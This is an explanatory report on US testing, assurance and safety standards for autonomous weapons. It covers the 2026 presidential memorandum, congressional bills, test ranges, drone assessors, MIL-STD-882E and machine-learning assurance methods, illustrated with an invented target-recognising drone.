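On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense (the "Secretary of War" in the memorandum) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April, but the defence act for 2024 requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

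The memorandum gives few details about the update. The new directive must ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Neither definition sets a time limit or mentions an operator. Stopping a drone before it hits a civilian lorry would count as corrective action, but grounding the fleet afterwards might too. Steerability seems to depend mainly on how developers build and train a system. The memorandum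 does not use the phrase "human judgment", so whether the requirement survives depends largely on whether the new directive keeps it.

The definition of robustness is more demanding because it covers how well a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Testers would have to test the drone beyond the operating envelope its maker claims. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The drone's maker could then no longer send units a substantially retrained recogniser unannounced.

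The memorandum's plans for test facilities and methods are at an early stage. It gave White House officials and several agencies 90 days to draw up a plan for computing resources, which should include an "AI test range" for national security uses if Congress provides the money. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Two White House officials are to review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret.

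Shanahan, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and put the right emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. Horowitz, another former Pentagon AI policy official, helped to write the Biden administration's policies and also saw more continuity than change. But Breaking Defense points out that how the safeguards work in practice will depend heavily on the details of the updated directive.

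### The bills in Congress

Congress could make some of these choices itself instead of leaving them to the Pentagon. On 8 June 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put a version of the review into law. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets two such levels, but it defines them by the risk to human life or safety if a weapon fails. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify what a person must do at either level. The drone would clearly be Level 2, but its testers would still not know how much time the operator needs.

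The Coons-Reed bill would give the reviews to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone, who would consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. It would also extend the reviews to AI capabilities in general, so the version of the drone whose operator picks each target would probably need one because of its recogniser. That version is exempt today. Each verification would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants, which could include dozens of monthly updates.

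The bill's exceptions are broader than the directive's in one respect, because weapons that qualify would also be exempt from the bill's own testing duties. One exception covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. To use it, the Secretary must find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the defence committees, any of which can object within 30 days. The bill would make the test director responsible for ensuring that the systems it covers are adequately tested, however they are bought.

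The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows their text but is more specific about controls. Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses across the department.

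The targeting records and the repository would probably help testers most. If the drone hit a lorry, investigators could see what the recogniser had detected and with what confidence, provided the drone had sent the record back before it exploded. Testers could use reports of near misses to choose which conditions to try next. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

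The House bill covers autonomous weapons much more briefly. It would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy, including the directive. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force. That would help establish who is responsible for a wrong strike, but it would not require the drone to have an abort button. The bill would also set up a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

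The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, and the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. Congress does not appear to have passed a final act by early December, though the latest evidence is indirect. The committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a Pentagon memo of 30 November still left open the possibility that legislation for such a command would not arrive.

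## Test laboratories, ranges and outside assessors

An operational test agency can plan the drone's test, but it also needs somewhere to fly it, instruments to record what happens and people who understand neural networks. It gets much of this from government test ranges, research centres and university laboratories that work for the Pentagon under long contracts, and commercial firms. All of them call their work testing or assessment, but they do very different things. A range may measure how a whole aircraft behaves in the air, while a commercial firm may only check where the aircraft's chips came from.

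### Government ranges

A test range provides land or water, controlled airspace and instruments to track what happens there. Schauer (2026) reports in *New CsUAS designation for U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* that Yuma, an Army range in Arizona, is the US government's primary site for testing defences against small drones. The Army has set aside lanes at Yuma for these tests. In Defense Daily's *Army Establishes Dedicated Counter-Drone Testing Lanes At Yuma*, an official says the instruments there help vendors understand why their systems are failing.

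Tracking data can help testers work out why a system failed, which they could not learn from a simple count of hits and misses. If a drone dived on a lorry by mistake, for example, the data could help them determine whether the recogniser had misidentified the lorry or the autopilot had flown it into the wrong valley.

A test at a government range is not necessarily independent, because the range's customer may be the developer or the programme office. In September 2026, a Navy programme office used the Point Mugu Sea Range in California to demonstrate mission-planning software that it was responsible for delivering. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) describes how the office's staff wrote a plan, sent it to an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger and watched the aircraft carry it out. The demonstration is decent evidence that the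 software and the aircraft can exchange instructions, but much weaker evidence of how the aircraft would behave if the plan were wrong.

Companies can also use some U.S. Army ranges for internal research and experiments. The Army opened four ranges in the United States and one abroad to private industry in August 2026, according to its *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*. According to the State of Michigan (2026), a company can request time without a government contract. Sampson (2026) reports that Dugway Proving Ground offers tests of long-range weapons, while West Cibola Range currently takes only drones and counter-drone systems. If the drone's maker booked a week at West Cibola, it would presumably choose the targets and decide whom to tell about the results.

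### Research centres and university laboratories

The second group includes the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the non-profit MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their long relationships with the government let them build expertise that a test agency would struggle to hire for a single test.

Some of these organisations mainly develop methods. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which draws on several universities, has a multi-year contract with the test director's office. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes the first year of work under the contract. For one part of the work, the team reviewed 67 publications and interviewed 11 experts from government and industry. It also converted a radar's test plan, with the sensitive details removed, into a structured digital model. Other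 parts covered statistical ways of combining results from different test stages, software that automates attempts to break into a system, and methods for evaluating AI when testers know little about its algorithms.

None of this amounted to testing a particular weapon's autonomy. The team planned to try its methods on real Pentagon programmes the following year.

University researchers also use stand-ins for military systems. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif and colleagues used two commercial drones with cameras of different quality to study vehicle detection. Such experiments can show how to relate results from a cheap test to those from a more realistic one, but they cannot establish how well an army's own drone finds tanks.

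### Commercial assessors and the Blue List

The clearest public example of commercial assessment is the Blue List, a Pentagon list of small drones and components that military units may buy. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, started the list in 2020. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees the Pentagon's contracts, was due to take it over on 1 January 2026 (Gauvin, 2025: *DCMA's Blue List scales innovation, warfighter lethality*).

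DIU originally did the assessments itself, which caused bottlenecks. It then chose six outside organisations as "recognised assessors". Defense Daily's *Drone Assessors Selected To Help DIU Speed Inclusion On Blue UAS List* lists them as the industry association AUVSI and the companies Dark Wolf Solutions, Edgesource, Legion X, Modern Technology Solutions and SpiderOak. Applicants had to show technical expertise, independence, reasonable costs and experience reporting to the government.

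*DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026) reports that one drone company submitted the first documents for its application in September 2025 and was among the first to use an outside assessor under DCMA. Under this process, the company hires and pays the assessor.

The scope of a Blue UAS assessment comes from legal limits on who may own the manufacturer and where critical parts may come from, and from federal cyber-security standards. According to Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors*, an account of a DIU briefing held before the scheme began, assessors examine the company's ownership, take the drone apart to trace its electronics, and attack its software as an intruder would. They need the physical drone because the manufacturer's parts list may be wrong or incomplete.

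The assessors use a common playbook instead of a test set. DIU planned to publish it so that manufacturers would know what to expect. Publishing does little harm for a check on where a radio chip came from, since a manufacturer with a banned chip still has to replace it, but the test pictures for an image recogniser have to stay secret.

During the assessment, the company's staff were unsure whether a few components complied, and the assessor and DCMA answered their questions within days. After an assessment, the assessor reports to the government, which decides whether to add the drone to the list. The company had its listing by late July 2026, at most 11 months after its first submission.

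DIU also planned to reassess every listed drone periodically, though the briefing gave no interval. The list shows buyers which drones have passed, but neither account mentions publishing the assessors' reports. The company's programme manager told DCMA that being on the list increases sales.

These checks address real risks, including hidden foreign components and weak protection against hackers. They do not test autonomy, so a drone could pass every one and still mistake buses for tanks. UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS* gives the conditions for the higher tier, the Select list, as legal compliance, cyber-security, a military sponsor or competitive selection, and authorisation to operate. These conditions do not include a standard test of how a drone recognises targets or decides what to do.

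### What the laboratory can see

The faults a laboratory can find in an autonomous system depend on how much access the developer gives it. In a "black-box" test, engineers see only the system's inputs and outputs. In a "white-box" test they know its internal workings, and in a "grey-box" test they know some of them. Seif and colleagues write that testers of military AI often have only partial access because companies develop the systems and separate government organisations test them.

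They do not sort faults by level of access, but for the invented drone the sorting would probably look like this. "Weights" are the numbers that training has set inside the recogniser's network.

| What the laboratory gets | What it can do | Faults it can find | Faults it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Show the drone different scenes and record its labels and dives | High rates of missed targets or false alarms in the conditions it tries | The causes, and failures in conditions it does not try |
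| Outputs, logs and software interfaces | Follow each picture through the drone's software, and feed recorded video straight into the recogniser | Lost video frames, badly set thresholds, errors where one program passes data to another | Gaps and mistakes in the training data |
| All of these, plus weights and training data | Inspect the training pictures and their labels, and calculate which small changes to a picture would alter its label | Missing conditions, wrong labels, test pictures that also appear in the training data, some signs of tampering | Faults that arise only in flight, unless it also flies the drone |

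Suppose a drone fails to detect 30 of 40 tanks at dusk. A laboratory that can see only the drone's outputs can still measure this failure and repeat the test at other light levels. It can then advise the army not to fly the drone at dusk, which may be all a commander needs to know.

The logs might show that the recogniser spotted 20 of the 30 missed tanks but gave them confidence scores just below the drone's threshold for attacking. The drone might have missed the other ten because its processor fell behind and dropped the relevant frames. These faults need different repairs. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the 20 tanks, but it would probably cause more false alarms and would not fix the dropped frames.

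The main advantage of deep access is that it helps testers decide what to test. With the training data, the laboratory might find that only 300 of 50,000 pictures were taken at dusk, and that all 300 show tanks from the side. It could then predict that the drone would also struggle with tanks seen from behind at dusk, and test that next.

Full access is of limited use to a laboratory that lacks the time to examine what it is given. For one experiment, Seif and colleagues used a recogniser that someone else had trained on a public collection of images. They could have looked at every image but did not have time, so they classed the recogniser as grey-box. A contract that gives a laboratory the training data but only two weeks to study them has a similar effect.

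Seif and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to hand over its data share summaries instead, such as a map of where in the picture the recogniser makes most of its errors. Summaries protect trade secrets and can guide later tests. But the company usually decides what goes into them, and an average over all flights could hide the failures at dusk. Testers can partly guard against this by repeating a few of the company's tests and comparing the results. Seif and colleagues also recommend recording the conditions of each test and combining evidence from all three kinds of access.

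### Secret data

The army has data it cannot share with the manufacturer, such as pictures of a new enemy tank. An outside laboratory can use this data only if it has secure rooms and staff with security clearance.

One solution is for the manufacturer to deliver its trained image-recognition model to a government facility. Testers there run it on secret test images and send back only the scores, so the manufacturer never sees the images and the testers don't need to see the training data.

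However, scores alone give the manufacturer little help in fixing a fault. They can also weaken the test if the manufacturer sees them too often. A manufacturer that submits 50 versions of its recogniser and keeps the one with the highest score has partly fitted its product to the secret pictures without seeing them. Testers can limit the number of attempts or replace some of the pictures, but new pictures of enemy equipment may be hard to get.

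### Scarce ranges

Companies have waited up to 18 months to book an Army range, according to DefenseScoop (2026). With monthly retraining, the drone's recogniser could go through 18 versions in that time. The Army aims to cut the wait to 30 days by opening more ranges.

Even with shorter queues, a realistic test needs enemy-like vehicles for the drone to find and jamming strong enough to interfere with its radio link. Jamming can also disrupt civilian users of the same frequencies, so testers need permission as well as equipment. The Army planned a test event for September 2026 at Camp Grayling in Michigan that would imitate conditions in Ukraine. The event would help companies able to attend that week, but the army would still need its own tests modelled on the enemies it expects to fight.

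Congress has also authorised the Secretary of Defense to develop an Eastern Regional Range Complex for training, testing and experiments with autonomous systems, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1048* (2025). The authorisation does not in itself fund the complex.

### The proposed range in Mississippi

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) wants its own range for testing autonomous systems. On 20 May 2026 it published a notice about an "Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground" at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. Stennis already supports rocket tests and military research. It also has a large restricted airspace, access to waterways and relative isolation (Sampson, 2026, *Pentagon eyes drone testing ground in Mississippi*). SOCOM's commander has complained of a constant struggle to test new systems under current policies (Everstine, *SOCOM Plans New Autonomous Test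 Range In Mississippi*).

In May, the site was a large shared facility "in need of repair with minimal manning", according to USSOCOM's *JATF Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground* (2026). In the first stage, USSOCOM may renovate buildings, set up laboratories and classified rooms, improve access to the water, and add sensors and electronic warfare equipment. The final stage would add permanent staff and training courses. The notice gives no date or budget for either stage. The project is separate from the "AI test range" in Memorandum 11.

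SOCOM scheduled a meeting with companies, universities and national laboratories for 15 July. It planned to take proposals from 18 August to 18 September and hold an "assessment event" from 20 to 22 October, after which it could start negotiating agreements. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks autonomous warfare proving ground* (2026) gave later dates for proposals, mid-September to mid-October, so the timetable may have changed. SOCOM does not appear to have announced the result of the October event or any award by early December 2026. The proving ground therefore still seems to be at the planning stage, although special forces already use parts of the site for training.

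The phrase "assessment event" could mislead here, because companies at the Mississippi event were to pitch, demonstrate or discuss their proposals to a SOCOM panel. A similar event for computer vision software in October 2025 consisted of online briefings. SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* records that 12 of 100 submissions reached this stage and that eight government representatives listened to the presentations. Such presentations are a reasonable way to choose whom to talk to next, but they do not measure how often the software recognises a vehicle.

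If SOCOM completes the range, its independence will depend on who uses it and how. The notice calls for industry and universities to work inside the laboratory, where developers could find and fix faults quickly. It does not describe a separate test team or specify who would control the results. SOCOM would be both the host and a likely buyer, so a separate agency would need to plan any test used to decide whether to field a weapon.

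### Testers with interests of their own

The Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division runs test ranges and laboratories for Navy and Marine Corps aviation and also develops technology. In October 2026 it announced that a drone had landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot, using its camera to recognise the ship. The centre's own laboratory developed the guidance software, according to its statement in Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*. The centre's engineers also tested the software indoors above a scale model of a Navy patrol craft, as Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) shows.

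The same organisation therefore wrote the software, tested it and declared it ready for operational testing. The announcement does not give the number of landings the drone attempted or failed. None of this is improper for early development, and a separate Navy agency can still run the operational test. But that agency should treat the results as a developer's, even though they come from a government test centre.

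Private laboratories can have the same conflict. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Texas, lists both autopilot development and test systems among its work. It could reasonably test another company's autopilot, but the army should not ask it to judge an autopilot it developed itself. The law bars developers from setting the criteria for operational tests, but that does not ensure that a laboratory would be frank about a competitor's product, or about one from a company that might hire it next year.

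Dependence on a single customer is harder to avoid. The university team under Freeman and Kerr is independent of weapon manufacturers, but the test director's office both funds its research and asks it to review policy. A team in that position may hesitate to criticise the office's methods. Publication helps because other researchers can check the work. Freeman and colleagues count 17 reports and publications from the first year. Publication helps less with tests of actual weapons, since much of the evidence is likely to be classified or proprietary.

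Blue List assessments have two conflicts of interest. Manufacturers choose and pay their assessors, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness could lose business. AUVSI, which represents the drone industry, also assesses drones and helps develop the criteria, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*.

DIU tried to limit these risks by requiring assessors to avoid financial interests that could bias them, giving them all the same playbook and leaving the final decision to the government. The playbook makes it harder for an assessor to skip a check, but officials who read only the report may not notice that a check was done carelessly. DCMA could re-examine a random sample of drones, or assign the assessors itself and collect the fees. Assigning them would remove their incentive to be lenient, but it would weaken the competition that DIU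 hoped would lower costs for small companies.

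## Military safety standards and learned components

US programmes follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, when judging whether a weapon is safe enough to use. The standard applies to a manufacturer through its contract. If the contract names the standard but none of its optional tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are binding.

### Rating a hazard

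The process starts with hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally kills or injures people or damages property or the environment, so destroying an enemy tank as ordered is not a mishap. For the invented drone, one hazard is that the recogniser labels a civilian lorry as enemy armour while the warhead is live.

Engineers rate a possible mishap's severity and probability, then read the risk from a matrix. Any mishap that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more is Catastrophic, the highest severity.

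| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. A strike on a lorry can kill, so its risk stays at Medium or higher while the hazard exists.

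The standard describes each probability level for a single item and for a whole fleet, and the two descriptions can lead to different ratings. Suppose one drone in 200 will attack a civilian vehicle by mistake. For a single drone, that seems to fit Remote ("unlikely, but possible"), which makes the risk Serious. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, the army should expect about five such attacks, which fits Occasional ("will occur several times") and makes the risk High. The programme must record any numerical definitions it uses, so an outside assessor can at least check which description it applied.

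The programme then tries to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the methods by effectiveness. The best is a design that removes the hazard. Design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe rank second, followed by engineered features such as a lock that prevents the drone from diving outside a set area. Warnings to the operator rank fourth, and procedures and training rank last. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for a hazard that could kill, so requiring operators to watch for lorries would be a poor safeguard by itself.

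A designated official must accept any remaining risk before the drone exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must formally agree before the official accepts it.

### Rating the software

The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot estimate its reliability from the failure records of similar parts, as they would for a motor. Instead, they combine the severity of the mishap with how much control the software has over the hazard. This gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the level of rigour, or how much analysis and testing the software needs.

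The table applies the five control categories to functions of the drone and gives the index for a mishap that could kill. The examples are illustrative.

| Control category | What the software does | Example | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts when nobody can reliably detect and stop an error | The drone picks a target and dives too soon for the operator to react | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The drone picks a target, and a separate lock has time to stop the dive | 1 |
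| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete its command, with independent backups for every hazard | The operator picks each target and can check it with a second sensor | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A map of earlier sightings | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no bearing on safety | A log of flight hours | 5 |

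At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

If the drone picks its own targets, the recogniser gets index 1 whether or not there is time to abort a dive. A good abort button makes the drone safer but does not reduce the work required on the recogniser.

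The version in which the operator picks each target is harder to categorise. Its programme office would probably argue for category 3 because a person completes the command, but that category also requires redundant sources of information. An operator who sees only the drone's own video, with boxes drawn by the recogniser, has no second source. In that case the recogniser would belong in category 2 and need all the work required at index 1, even though this version is exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

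If the index 1 tasks are not completed, the programme can continue, but the programme manager must record the software's contribution to risk as High and then decide whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. A neural network can therefore enter service even when the required evidence cannot be produced, provided that someone with enough authority accepts the High risk.

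### The search for a successor

The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E is still in force, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) dates the amendment to 27 September 2023 and lists it as the current version. The amendment was part of a wider Pentagon effort to reduce harm to civilians.

Since 2021, a Pentagon working group has been considering whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian standards. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group's technical team found 62 gaps. If senior officials approved a revision, the Air Force would write a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in increments. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued one by early December 2026, but the firmest evidence dates from 1 May, when a Department of the Air Force safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cited 882E.

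The current edition contains no guidance on machine learning, as Green pointed out at a defence industry conference in 2023. "Autonomous" in its table of control categories refers to how much authority the software has, so a hand-written program and a neural network with the same authority get the same index and the same list of tasks.

### What DO-178C requires of ordinary code

MIL-STD-882E names the analyses but does not explain in detail how to do them. The Joint Services-Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programmes further guidance. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that MIL-STD-882E offers few specific measures for each level of risk and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

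Civil aviation has a much more detailed standard for software, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Aviation regulators accept it as a way of showing that airborne software is fit to fly, and some military aircraft programmes use it too. The standard has five levels, from A to E, based on the worst effect of a failure. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, 30 of which require checking by someone other than the author of the work.

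Under DO-178C, engineers break each system requirement into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

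At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a drone's autopilot turns for home if the drone has crossed the boundary, or if its battery is low and it has no target. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. In the first, the drone is inside the boundary with a low battery and no target, so it should turn back. The second differs from the first only in having a charged battery, and the third only in having a target. In both, the drone should carry on. The fourth repeats the third with the drone outside the boundary, where it should turn back. An assessor can read the rule, repeat the four tests and be fairly sure that the programmer wrote what the requirement specified.

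### Where the evidence fails for a neural network

The army can specify that the recogniser must find nine in ten armoured vehicles at two kilometres, but nobody can write the low-level requirements that define an armoured vehicle in terms of pixels. A rule that requires tracks, a turret and a gun would miss a tank behind a wall with only its turret showing. A rule loose enough to match that tank would also match excavators.

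The training pictures partly replace the missing requirement, but they do not show which cases have been left out. If they include no burnt-out tanks, nobody has decided how the recogniser should label one. Britain's Military Aviation Authority likewise identifies low-level requirements and their verification as a main difference between AI and ordinary software in *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025).

The next problem is tracing requirements to code. An engineer can point to the lines that make the autopilot turn back at the boundary, but not to any line or small group of weights that makes the recogniser leave buses alone, because nearly every weight can affect nearly every label. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of these parameters, which are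 generally not straightforward to interpret.

The recogniser contains ordinary code, which multiplies the weights by the pixel values and passes on the results. Engineers can and should trace and analyse that code, since a memory error there could freeze the drone in mid-dive. But if the weights are badly trained, the recogniser will still produce wrong labels even when the code runs correctly. Safety staff at the US Navy's aviation command similarly noted in slides that, unlike traditional code, code developed through AI needs the right training as well as the right algorithm (NAVAIR, 2021).

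Code coverage also stops being informative, because the same few loops process every picture. A single photograph of a field can run almost every line of the recogniser, so coverage would be close to 100 per cent after one test and would barely change after a million more. Researchers have tried counting how many of the network's internal units a set of pictures activates. This count varies more, but a unit does not correspond to a requirement, so activating it does not show that the network has learned anything in particular.

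Retraining complicates the last part of the evidence, the handling of changes. If a programmer alters the autopilot's low-battery rule, the trace shows which functions depend on it, and engineers can concentrate their new tests there. But retraining can alter every weight in the recogniser at once. Suppose versions 11 and 12 both label 900 of the same 1,000 test pictures correctly. Version 12 may still have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Testers can find those 40 by comparing the versions picture by picture, but they cannot find new errors on vehicles outside the test set.

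A system may also cause harm when nothing in it is broken. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how the car industry's standard ISO 21448 covers systems that cause harm while operating as intended, in situations beyond their capabilities. A recogniser that labels an unfamiliar bus as a tank fits that description, and its processor, camera and code may all be working correctly.

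MIL-STD-882E relies on analysis of software instead of estimating its probability of failure. Nearly the opposite approach suits a learned target recogniser, because analysing its code reveals little about what it will attack, while testers can measure its error rates on images. Those rates apply only to conditions like those in the test, and showing that an error is very rare takes a great many images.

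### What could fill the gap

The most direct substitute for the missing requirements is evidence about the training data. A developer can show where the pictures came from, who labelled them, how many labels a second person found wrong, and how many pictures there are for each combination of light, season and viewing angle. The developer can also state the operating envelope precisely, so that testers know which combinations to look for. For the drone, "daylight" is too vague to check, but "sun at least ten degrees above the horizon, no snow, range under two kilometres" is specific enough. Neither the data evidence nor the stated envelope proves that the recogniser learned the right thing from the pictures.

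SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are trying to turn such evidence into a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, for civil aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, and it is unclear whether they have since issued a final version. The draft concentrates on models that stay fixed after training, such as the drone's recogniser. It adds requirements for data and training, and leaves the conventional code around the model to existing standards such as DO-178C. If regulators accept it, a military programme could use it too, but a civil standard will not cover enemy deception, such as tanks painted to look like buses.

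US military guidance on software safety for AI is still patchy. The 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems says that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is "no longer feasible for many AI components". It leaves fuller discussion of testers' role in safety engineering to later editions, as the Department of Defense develops its policies and standards. The Army office that certifies the safety of aviation and missile equipment uses risk assessments, and DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* says that the techniques and criteria need to be adapted for AI-enabled software. Devoid and Middendorf go further in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, arguing that learned components need a specialised safety process.

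More specific guidance exists. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online Pentagon course on AI and system safety that draws on "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". The course covers a criticality index for machine-learning functions and the evidence engineers need to show they have completed the AI tasks. The guidance seems to supply the missing connection between the recogniser and the 882E tables, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. An outside assessor without access to it could not judge whether a programme had followed it.

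### AMLAS, stage by stage

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or fit for a stated use. For the drone, the main claim might be that the recogniser does not create an unacceptable risk to civilians within its operating envelope. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, support that claim.

The University of York's method for building such a case is called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* says AMLAS covers six stages of a model's life, with a pattern for the argument at each stage. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the stages might apply to the recogniser.

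1. **Scope.** The team takes the hazard of a strike on a civilian lorry from the safety analysis of the whole drone. It then works out what the recogniser must do to prevent one and what it can leave to the autopilot, the operator and any separate safeguards.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns that into requirements that it can measure. The recogniser may label no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as armour at the range where the drone commits to a dive. It must stay within that limit in rain, and when a building hides up to half the vehicle.
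3. **Data.** The team checks that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Street-level photographs of lorries are not very relevant to a drone that looks down from 300 metres. A set whose few dusk pictures all show tanks from the side is incomplete. The pictures for final verification stay separate, like the Pentagon testers' secret set.
4. **Training.** The developers record why they chose this network and these settings, and test it as they go. They might accept slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, in which case the record should explain why.
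5. **Verification.** People who did not train the model test it on data that the developers have not seen. If it labels four civilian lorries in 1,000 as armour, it has failed, and the team has to go back to the training, the data or the requirements.
6. **Deployment.** The team puts the recogniser into the drone and checks that it still meets its requirements with the real camera and processor. It also plans how to detect conditions outside the envelope and what the drone should do then.

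AMLAS is more useful here than a trace from requirements to code because it covers the stages at which errors get into a learned component. An assessor who finds that the drone mistakes buses for tanks at dusk can work back through the verification set, the training pictures and the requirements to find where dusk conditions were left out.

The method covers only the learned component. A recogniser could pass all six stages, and the drone carrying it could still dive too early or fail to respond to the abort button. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Guidance* offers a companion method, SACE, for autonomous systems as a whole. *The Safety of Autonomy* presents this approach as a supplement to established safety engineering, so the drone programme would still need to work through the 882E tables.

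### A framework for US defence programmes

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes assurance cases for Pentagon programmes, which are not required to follow it. The team came from the Pentagon's chief AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

It has three phases. In the first, the developer describes the mission and the system, breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and decides what evidence each will need and who will review it. In the second, the developer tests the system, fixes problems and builds the case until the reviewers accept it. The third lasts as long as the system is in service and includes monitoring the system and reassessing it at regular intervals and after major changes. Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common change, but they leave each programme to decide how much reassessment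 it needs.

Their main argument for a single case is that separate reviews can each pass a system and miss a danger that none of them covers. A cyber-security team might check the drone's radio link, and a safety board might confirm that its mechanical parts are reliable, without either considering how a patterned sticker affects the recogniser. The single case is also supposed to save time, because the developer can use the same evidence for several offices instead of repeating tests for each.

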